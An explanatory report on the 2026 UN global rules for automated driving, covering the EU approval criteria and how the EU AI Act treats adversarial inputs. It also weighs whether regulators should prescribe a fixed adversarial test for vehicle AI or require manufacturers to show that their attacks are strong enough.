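On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test environments, continuous monitoring after launch and a device that records safety data. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and road tests as the three required kinds of validation.

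In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules deliberately rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. RAND calculated that no road test of practical length could show before launch that a system causes as few deaths as a human driver, which helps explain this choice.

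The rules come in two forms because countries belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) started a six-month objection period for Regulation 185 on 30 July. The regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. UN News had expected the new rules to enter into force in about a month.

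The global technical regulation must be adopted into national law before it applies. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member country is expected to start adopting all or part of it, or to say why it can't. China is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

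### European law

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles, suggests a target of one death per ten million hours of operation as a possible criterion for bringing a system to market. By the rule of three, demonstrating this on the road would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 cars driving nonstop. A manufacturer therefore has to rely heavily on simulation and on a model of how often each danger occurs.

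The EU AI Act is the only document in the table that names adversarial examples. It requires developers of high-risk AI systems to take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model fail. But this duty doesn't apply directly to cars, which come under separate vehicle law. The Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Even for the systems it covers directly, the Act doesn't specify an attack or a minimum score.

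### Should there be a fixed test?

A good argument against a standard attack is that manufacturers could train their models to resist it while leaving them vulnerable to others, as happened when Chen and colleagues trained a sign detector on one type of altered sign. A Dutch proposal of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, moves further away from standard tests. It would regulate AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's processes for data, development, testing and monitoring, which would avoid product-specific test procedures and new approvals after model updates.

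The weakness of this approach is that a manufacturer can honestly report that an attack failed when the attack was too weak. Several published defences looked strong only because they were tested against weak attacks. A regulator could require evidence of the attack's strength without prescribing the attack, for example by asking the manufacturer to show that the attack defeats an unprotected version of the model. The manufacturer would also have to repeat the search after each software update.

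There is still time to add such a requirement. The working group behind the UN rules plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.
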